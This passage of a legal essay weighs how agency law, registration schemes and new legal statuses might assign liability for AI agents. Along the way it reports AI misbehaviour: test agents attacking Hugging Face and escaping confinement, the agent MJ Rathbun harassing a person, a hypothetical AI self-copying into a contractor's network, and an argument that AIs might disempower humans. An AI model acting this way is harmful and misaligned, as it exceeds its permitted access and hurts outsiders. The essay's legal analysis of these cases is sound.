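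That test would change the result for the file-tidying agent. Its victims struggle under product liability law because one error in 10,000 may be an acceptable rate. An employer cannot use that argument. If a clerk shreds a client's wedding photographs by mistake, the firm pays for the loss, even if the clerk had a spotless record. If the developer counted as the agent's employer, most of the 100 victims a day would win.

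But the family in Lyon gave the agent its task, so they, rather than the developer, look like the employer, and they would be suing over the carelessness of their own servant. Lior recognises that an AI system can have several possible principals. The analogy works best when the victim is an outsider and one company both built and ran the agent, as with OpenAI and Hugging Face.

The comparison with a competent person also gets harder as the work becomes less like anything a person would do, such as opening thousands of connections to a website in one night. If a hospital's AI misses a tumour that most radiologists would also have missed but a rival system would have found, the hospital is excused under a human standard but not under one based on other AI systems. The second standard, however, brings back the comparison of error rates that the employee analogy seemed to avoid.

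*Acting with AI* (2026) suggests different rules for different ways of working with AI. When a person uses an AI system only as a tool, the law on defects and warnings would apply. When the person and the system plan the work together, courts would borrow the test for independent contractors, which depends on how much control the person had. This is sensible for a user at a desk, but it helps less with the AI agent MJ Rathbun, whose owner says the point was to leave it alone.

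### What a model knows

Agency law treats a principal as knowing what the agent knows, if the fact matters to the agent's work. Otherwise a company could avoid knowing damaging information by making sure that only its staff read it.

Suppose a factory in Gdansk uses an AI agent to sort and summarise its maintenance emails. A mechanic reports a cracked weld in a boiler, and the agent leaves it out of the summary. The factory then insures the boiler and tells the insurer that it knows of no defects. If a human assistant had read the email, the law would treat the factory as knowing about the crack. If the agent is a tool, the factory is in the same position as if nobody had opened the email.

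DeMott thinks that imputing an AI agent's knowledge to the company using it could "simplify litigation", since outsiders find it hard to prove what a company knew. She also sees that the company could then be treated as knowing everything its agent had processed or could have inferred. Mik adds that the imputation rule concerns knowledge in human brains. A language model's knowledge is in its weights and is hard to extract.

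The problem is smaller if courts separate what the model absorbed in training from what it read on the job. The model might have been trained on a local newspaper's report about the factory's boilers, but counting that as the factory's knowledge would mean every business renting the same model knew about the boilers too. The mechanic's email, however, reached this agent during this task, and there will be a log entry for it. A rule limited to such material would be close to the one for employees.

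The rule would still be demanding. An agent can read 4,000 emails a day, so the factory would count as knowing far more than a competitor that leaves its emails unread. Some companies might respond by having their agents read less. It would be better to have the agents report anything dangerous, as a good assistant does.

The same rule would settle the Lisbon hotel case, because the travel agency would count as knowing what its AI agent wrote about the missing zero. It would also help LASST, because the doubts that OpenAI's agents recorded during the attack would count as the company's own. OpenAI could answer that agency law makes an exception when an agent acts against its principal, and cite the secrets its agents read on the company's own systems. But that exception fits a dishonest employee better than it fits software that was trying to get a good test score.

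### Mobley v Workday

The agent in one American case is a company, although the case is often cited as the first in which a court treated AI as a legal agent.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software and was rejected every time. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12.55 in the morning. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers. American discrimination statutes apply to employers, which they define to include "any agent" of an employer.

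In the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin let the case go ahead on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. The complaint alleged that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting candidates or moving them forward. She contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet program that an employer uses to filter out everybody over forty. The spreadsheet's maker is not an agent, because its program plays no part in deciding whom to hire.

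Lin held that Workday could be the employers' agent, but her order does not make the software anyone's agent. When she wrote that the statutes do not distinguish between delegating work to "an automated agent versus a live human one", she was explaining why Workday could not avoid liability by using software to do what it had agreed to do.

Her reasoning is awkward because agency requires the principal's control, yet part of her case for making Workday liable was that its customers did not appear to control it tightly. Chang answers that employers keep a right of control even if they cannot see how the software ranks people. They can switch features off, audit the results, overrule a rejection or cancel the contract. That is enough for agency, though the control is weak if the employer never learns why anyone was rejected.

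Workday has not lost the case. Lin threw out the claims of intentional discrimination in 2024, leaving those based on unequal effects. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed people over forty to join the age claim as a group. In May 2026 a magistrate judge let Workday keep its bias tests secret because its lawyers had run them to give legal advice, Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. In June Lin allowed claims under Californian law, holding that Workday is responsible for its own conduct whether or not its customers are liable.

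According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), more than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up that group and to refuse wider classes, which it says could include millions of applicants. It argues that the employers' recruiters make the decisions, that each customer switches on and configures the features, and that there is no evidence the software scored most of the people who joined. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

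The order's approach could apply to companies that supply AI agents to consumers. OpenAI ran Operator on its own service, took on Fowler's shopping and let him take over at any time, so a court might find that OpenAI itself was his legal agent. OpenAI's terms could deny this, but Chang points out that a contract's label does not settle the matter if the elements of agency are present. As his agent, OpenAI would owe Fowler loyalty as well as care. For example, it could not take a secret commission from a grocer for sending him there. None of the rules on tools, animals or electronic agents would prevent such a commission.

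## Proposals for a category between thing and person

Some lawmakers and scholars would rather create a new legal category for AI agents than borrow an old one. The best-known proposal came from the European Parliament, which in February 2017 asked the European Commission to consider a special legal status for robots in the long run. The most sophisticated robots would be "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused.

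### Electronic persons

According to a draft of the European Parliament's report, quoted in *Servers and Waiters* (Cofone, 2018), the more autonomous robots are, "the less they can be considered simple tools" of a manufacturer, owner or user, so the law needs rules that make the machine itself at least partly responsible. Cofone says Parliament declared robots to be persons, but the final resolution only listed personhood among several options for the Commission to study.

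Suppose a delivery robot in Tallinn knocks over a cyclist, who breaks a wrist. If the robot were an electronic person, the cyclist would sue the robot. But the robot would have no money to pay damages unless somebody funded or insured it. Parliament suggested compulsory insurance and a compensation fund in the same resolution, and either could compensate the cyclist without making the robot a person.

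Later that year, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant published the standard objection, that people would use AI with legal personality to shield themselves from liability. *Beyond Tools and Persons* (Ning and Ding, 2026) calls this "responsibility laundering".

More than twenty governments belonged to the International Tin Council, which tried to keep the price of tin steady. In October 1985 it ran out of money, owing banks and metal traders hundreds of millions of pounds. The House of Lords held in 1989 that the council was a legal person separate from its members, so the creditors could not make the governments pay. An electronic person with no money would leave the cyclist in the same position as those creditors.

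Companies also limit their owners' liability, and most legislators accept this because it encourages investment. In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach proposes limited liability as a reward for people who register their AI agents, though courts could still hold them personally liable in cases of abuse. This could persuade a business that expects lawsuits to register, but it offers little to somebody who expects never to be identified.

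The Commission did not pursue the idea of electronic persons. In 2019 its expert group on liability concluded that existing persons could be held responsible for the harm that autonomous technology causes, and that new laws aimed at people should fill any gaps. In October 2020 Parliament itself told the Commission that AI systems should not have legal personality.

### A scale from tool to person

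Cofone thinks it is a mistake to make lawmakers choose between tools and persons at all. Between them, the law already has rules for animals, children and companies. Cofone would place each AI system on a continuum and borrow the rules of whatever it most resembles there. The scale uses three characteristics that the law professor Ryan Calo had identified in robots:

- **Emergence** is unpredictability in how a system turns what it takes in from the world into action. Purely random behaviour does not count.
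- **Embodiment** is the ability to act on the physical world directly.
- **Social valence** is the degree to which people treat the system as if it were human.

Cofone gives embodiment little weight. It matters mainly because American tort law treats physical harm differently from financial loss. The table places the three incidents on the scale.

| | Emergence | Embodiment | Social valence |
|---|---|---|---|
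| OpenAI's test agents | High: they attacked a company nobody had pointed them at | None | Low: nobody dealt with them as if they were human |
| MJ Rathbun | High: it wrote an article nobody had asked for | None | High: it argued with a human being and tried to shame him |
| Operator | Low: it bought the kind of thing it was looking for | None, though real eggs arrived | Low |

On this scale, MJ Rathbun ranks closest to a person, and the agents that did the most damage rank second. That is a reasonable description of how people experienced them, but the scale can identify the right comparison and still leave open who is liable. If MJ Rathbun resembles a child, for example, an English court would make the parent pay only if the parent had been careless, whereas a French court would make the parent pay regardless.

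Cofone says that emergence helps to determine how far other people should be liable, because it affects what they could foresee. But if less predictable agents meant less liability, a developer would benefit from building an agent that nobody understands. The European Parliament's argument had the same weakness. A court can avoid this problem by treating the decision to release an unpredictable agent as a reason for more liability, as strict liability rules do.

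### Three tiers of robots and AI agents

Ning and Ding go further than Cofone by attaching a set of rules to each status. They rate a system as minimal, moderate or deep on four dimensions: cyber (computing and data), physical, social, and thinking (planning and setting goals). They then sort systems into three tiers.

| Tier | Typical examples | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Confined actors | Factory robots, diagnostic AI | Stricter product liability and safety certification |
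| Socially aware interactors | Companion robots, AI tutors | Duties of care towards the people who rely on them, and limited rights for the system |
| Fully integrated agents | Future systems that run a city | A tailored form of legal personhood |

The social score counts most, and a moderate one is enough to make a system a candidate for the second tier. Systems can also move between tiers. For example, a cleaning robot can become an old person's main companion without any change to its hardware. Regulators would therefore reassess systems after a major software update, after perhaps a year in use, or when people report a change.

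The incidents show a problem with that weighting. OpenAI's test agents scored high on computing and thinking but had almost no social life, so they would be confined actors even though they had just escaped from confinement. MJ Rathbun took part in a community of programmers and would probably be a socially aware interactor. The limited rights in that tier include protection against arbitrary deactivation, which makes sense for a companion robot whose removal would distress an elderly patient but would be strange for an agent that was publishing attacks on Shambaugh. The social score measures how deeply a system is involved in people's lives, so harassment can raise it.

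### Which AI did it

Any legal status has to attach to something, and it is often unclear where one AI agent ends and the next begins. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib 2026) illustrates this with an imagined household that lets an AI improve its slow internet connection. The AI makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a cluster of cheap agents. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the household has been using a defence contractor's network. The cluster no longer exists, and every surviving system says that it acted within its instructions. The original AI and its copies could count as one agent or eighteen, and the other models could be part of the same agent or separate from it.

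Arbel and colleagues distinguish two ways of identifying AIs. "Thin" identity ties each act to a human being, much as banks must know who their customers are. "Thick" identity tells one AI from another by finding units with stable goals of their own. They want both because they think the law will have to act on AIs directly. If an agent hides what it is doing, suing its owner may come too late to change its behaviour, and punishing the wrong agent deters nobody.

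Their solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which human beings own and AIs run. It can hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. It would work like this:

1. People form an A-corp, and a public register records who they are.
2. The government issues the A-corp a digital key. An act counts as the A-corp's act only if somebody uses the key to sign it.
3. The owners give the key to an AI manager, which can grant narrower permissions to other agents.
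4. If the A-corp does harm, a court can take its money and computing power. The owners may be liable as well if they could reasonably have prevented the harm.

The key and the register supply thin identity, while thick identity is supposed to develop over time. Agents need computing power whatever their goals, so the manager has a reason to share the key only with agents that share its goals. A-corps that choose badly lose their resources and disappear. Those that survive should behave as single actors that respond to fines.

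Two governments are considering AI-run companies. *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) describes a proposal for a legal entity through which an AI agent could sign contracts, own property and be sued, under a supervised trial scheme. In May 2026 the Argentine government sent Congress a bill on "Automated Companies", which would carry the word "Automatizada" in their names and answer with their assets for harm their agents caused. In *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Arbel and colleagues argue that this would label the companies without restraining them, because without keys or a register of owners a victim cannot tell which company's agents did the harm.

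The A-corp proposal could leave victims without full compensation. Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) summarises a paper in which Claudio Zucca, of the European Investment Bank, notes that AI entities cost almost nothing to create. Suppose a courier firm in Antwerp has €2 million and uses 20 AI agents, one of which causes a loss of €400,000. If the firm runs the agents itself, it can cover the loss. If it puts each agent in an A-corp with a legal minimum of €10,000, the victim may get only €10,000. If the law required €10,000 for each agent and at least five agents in each A-corp, the victim might get only €50,000.

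Zucca adds that many such entities may run on the same model, so one defect can make them all fail at once. An insurer that expects one or two of the 20 to fail in a year cannot cover all 20 failing in one night. The developer is best placed to prevent this but, according to Zucca, now bears only a small part of the cost.

Arbel and colleagues reply that large companies have not split themselves into millions of subsidiaries, because doing so would hamper their work. Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, doubts that this would hold back an AI agent, which may have no internal operations to hamper. An agent could also act without its key to avoid being traced. The threat of losing money may not deter every agent. OpenAI's test agents wanted a good score, and nothing suggests that a fine on a company would have mattered to them.

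Hugging Face would probably be worse off under this model. OpenAI built and ran the agents and has the money to pay. If a laboratory could run its hacking tests through a small A-corp, the victim would first have to show that the laboratory could reasonably have prevented the attack.

### The human beings behind an idol

Shruti Rajagopalan, an economist at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, thinks legal status is the wrong place to look for a solution. In a paper whose abstract Marginal Revolution reproduces in *Governing agentic AI*, she argues that for two thousand years, non-human legal persons have worked through human officeholders whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. Her examples are the Roman *universitas* (a body such as a town or an association), the corporation, the Hindu idol, the *waqf* (an Islamic endowment) and the river.

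In India, for example, a Hindu idol can own land and sue, but a human manager, the shebait, looks after its property, and a court can remove a shebait who mismanages it. In 1925 the Privy Council in London, then the highest court for India, heard a family dispute over whether one member could move the family's idol to another house. The judges sent the case back so that a disinterested person could represent the idol.

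The case of two Indian rivers supports her argument even better. It shows that making something a legal person does little for claimants unless somebody accepts responsibility for it. In March 2017 a court in the state of Uttarakhand declared the Ganges and the Yamuna legal persons and named senior officials as their guardians. The state government appealed, asking among other things whether its officials would have to compensate people when the rivers flooded. India's Supreme Court suspended the ruling that July.

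An AI agent reverses this arrangement, because it acts without any legal status and sometimes no human holds the responsible position. Rajagopalan sorts agents into three groups. In the first, one firm builds and deploys the agent, as OpenAI did in the Hugging Face breach. In the second, the developer and the deployer are separate but known. In the third, nobody can identify either. She tests agency law, product liability, enterprise liability, negligence and strict liability on each group, and finds that all five fail in the third because there is nobody to hold responsible. Making the agent a legal person would not help, because the lawsuit would then have "a caption without a representative, assets, or a mechanism for cessation".

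### Six layers

Her alternative borrows from the rules for aircraft, ships, drones, driverless cars and road haulage. The table lists its six layers with their equivalents in transport.

| Layer | For an AI agent | In transport |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | A record shows who stands behind it | The register of aircraft |
| Identification | It presents its identifier whenever it acts | A drone broadcasts its identity in flight |
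| Verification | Others can check that the identifier is genuine | An inspector compares a ship with its papers |
| Financial responsibility | Somebody proves that money is available, in proportion to what the agent may do | A haulage firm proves that it has insurance |
| Lifecycle traceability | Records follow it through updates and changes of owner | An aircraft's maintenance log goes to each new owner |
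| Suspension | An authority can stop it | California suspended the robotaxi company Cruise's driverless permits in 2023 |

The layers depend on each other. A register does not help Shambaugh if the agent never has to show its number, and a number does not help if anyone can copy it.

The obvious objection is that the worst owners will not register their agents. Rajagopalan, whom Pearson quotes, answers by analogy with the law of the sea, under which a ship that belongs to no country attracts enforcement for that reason alone. An unregistered agent would be "presumptively unlawful", and every law-abiding provider could refuse to serve it. Pearson thinks the best place to check registration is where agents get their computing power, since none can run without it. This would miss agents that run open models on their owners' machines, use stolen credentials, or rent from foreign providers that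 do not check.

A register would also expose harmless hobbyists who prefer to stay anonymous. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) offers a partial solution: a registry that lets anyone verify that an identified legal person stands behind an agent without learning who that person is, though a court would still need a way to get the name.

People who disagree about AI personhood often agree about registration. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield 2026) includes the registration and identification of autonomous agents in the basic legal machinery that AI needs. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre 2026) argues that AI personhood is unjustified and disastrous, but it also recommends registration, along with human control. The A-corp depends on a register too. This suggests that the register provides most of the benefit and that corporate status adds less than its supporters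 hope.

### Persons in their own right

All these proposals concern practical convenience. Even the top tier of Ning and Ding's scheme would grant personhood much like a company's. *From Slaves to Synths* (2026) distinguishes that kind of personality, which determines who can act, from a second kind, which determines who ought to matter.

Alexander and colleagues make the most careful case for the second kind. They distinguish fictional persons such as companies, which the law creates, from human beings, whom it only recognises. The United Nations uses "legal identity" to mean the official recognition that a human being gets through birth registration and loses with a death certificate. It brings rights such as life, due process and freedom from slavery.

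They are concerned about whether the law will remain coherent as a whole. People may want to marry companion robots, leave them money or set them free, which the law does not allow with an object. Making such a robot a fictional person would solve some of the problems, but the law could withdraw that status as easily as it granted it. They tentatively favour legal identity for some advanced future systems that can be told apart from one another, and think that treating AI as an object is adequate for the systems of 2025. They also expect hybrid categories to fail, which would rule out most of the proposals above.

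The condition about telling systems apart is hard to meet. If a company starts two thousand copies of an agent for an afternoon's work, it is unclear whether it has created two thousand holders of a right to life or one. Hoel and Aguirre argue that even a conscious AI would have the wrong kind of consciousness for personhood, and that the tendency of current systems to run in swarms makes the mismatch worse.

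One argument for AI rights doesn't depend on consciousness. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein reason that an AI with its own goals and no lawful way to pursue them expects humans to shut it down if they catch it, so its best strategy is to disempower them first. A right to own property and make contracts would give it something to lose. Pearson worries that teaching agents to want money could make them more ruthless. Salib and Goldstein's argument also has little bearing on agents with limited autonomy, whose goals come from someone else.

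In a July 2025 discussion paper, the Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises on law reform, described legal personality for AI as a potentially radical option. The Commission thought that current systems might not be advanced enough to justify it, but that AI was developing fast enough to make it worth discussing now. It made no recommendation.

### When nobody can find the deployer

The hardest test for these proposals is an agent like MJ Rathbun in the days before its owner came forward.

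| Proposal | What the victim can claim against | Does it stop the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic person | The agent's fund, if somebody paid into one | No |
| Cofone's scale | Whoever answers for the nearest equivalent, if they can be found | No |
| Ning and Ding's tiers | The agent's maker, if known | No, and the second tier may protect it |
| A-corp | The A-corp's assets, if the agent signed with its key | Only by taking its resources |
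| Six layers | The financial backing, if the agent was registered | Yes, where providers check |
| Legal identity | The agent itself, which may own nothing | Only after due process |

The six layers do best, mainly because they make such cases rarer. MJ Rathbun's owner eventually apologised, which suggests that the owner would have registered or given up the experiment if the website had insisted on registration. Either would have helped Shambaugh more than a right to sue the agent. An A-corp might have had the same effect, but only if websites refused agents without a key, in which case the effect would come from the refusal.

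None of the proposals compensates the victim of an unregistered agent. Britain compensates people injured by untraced drivers without changing the legal status of cars, through the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which motor insurers pay for. A levy on AI developers, or on companies that sell computing power, could pay for a similar fund. The bureau restricts claims for property damage by untraced drivers because they are easy to fake. A fund for AI victims would be even more exposed to fraud, since anyone could set an anonymous agent on their own website and claim for the damage.
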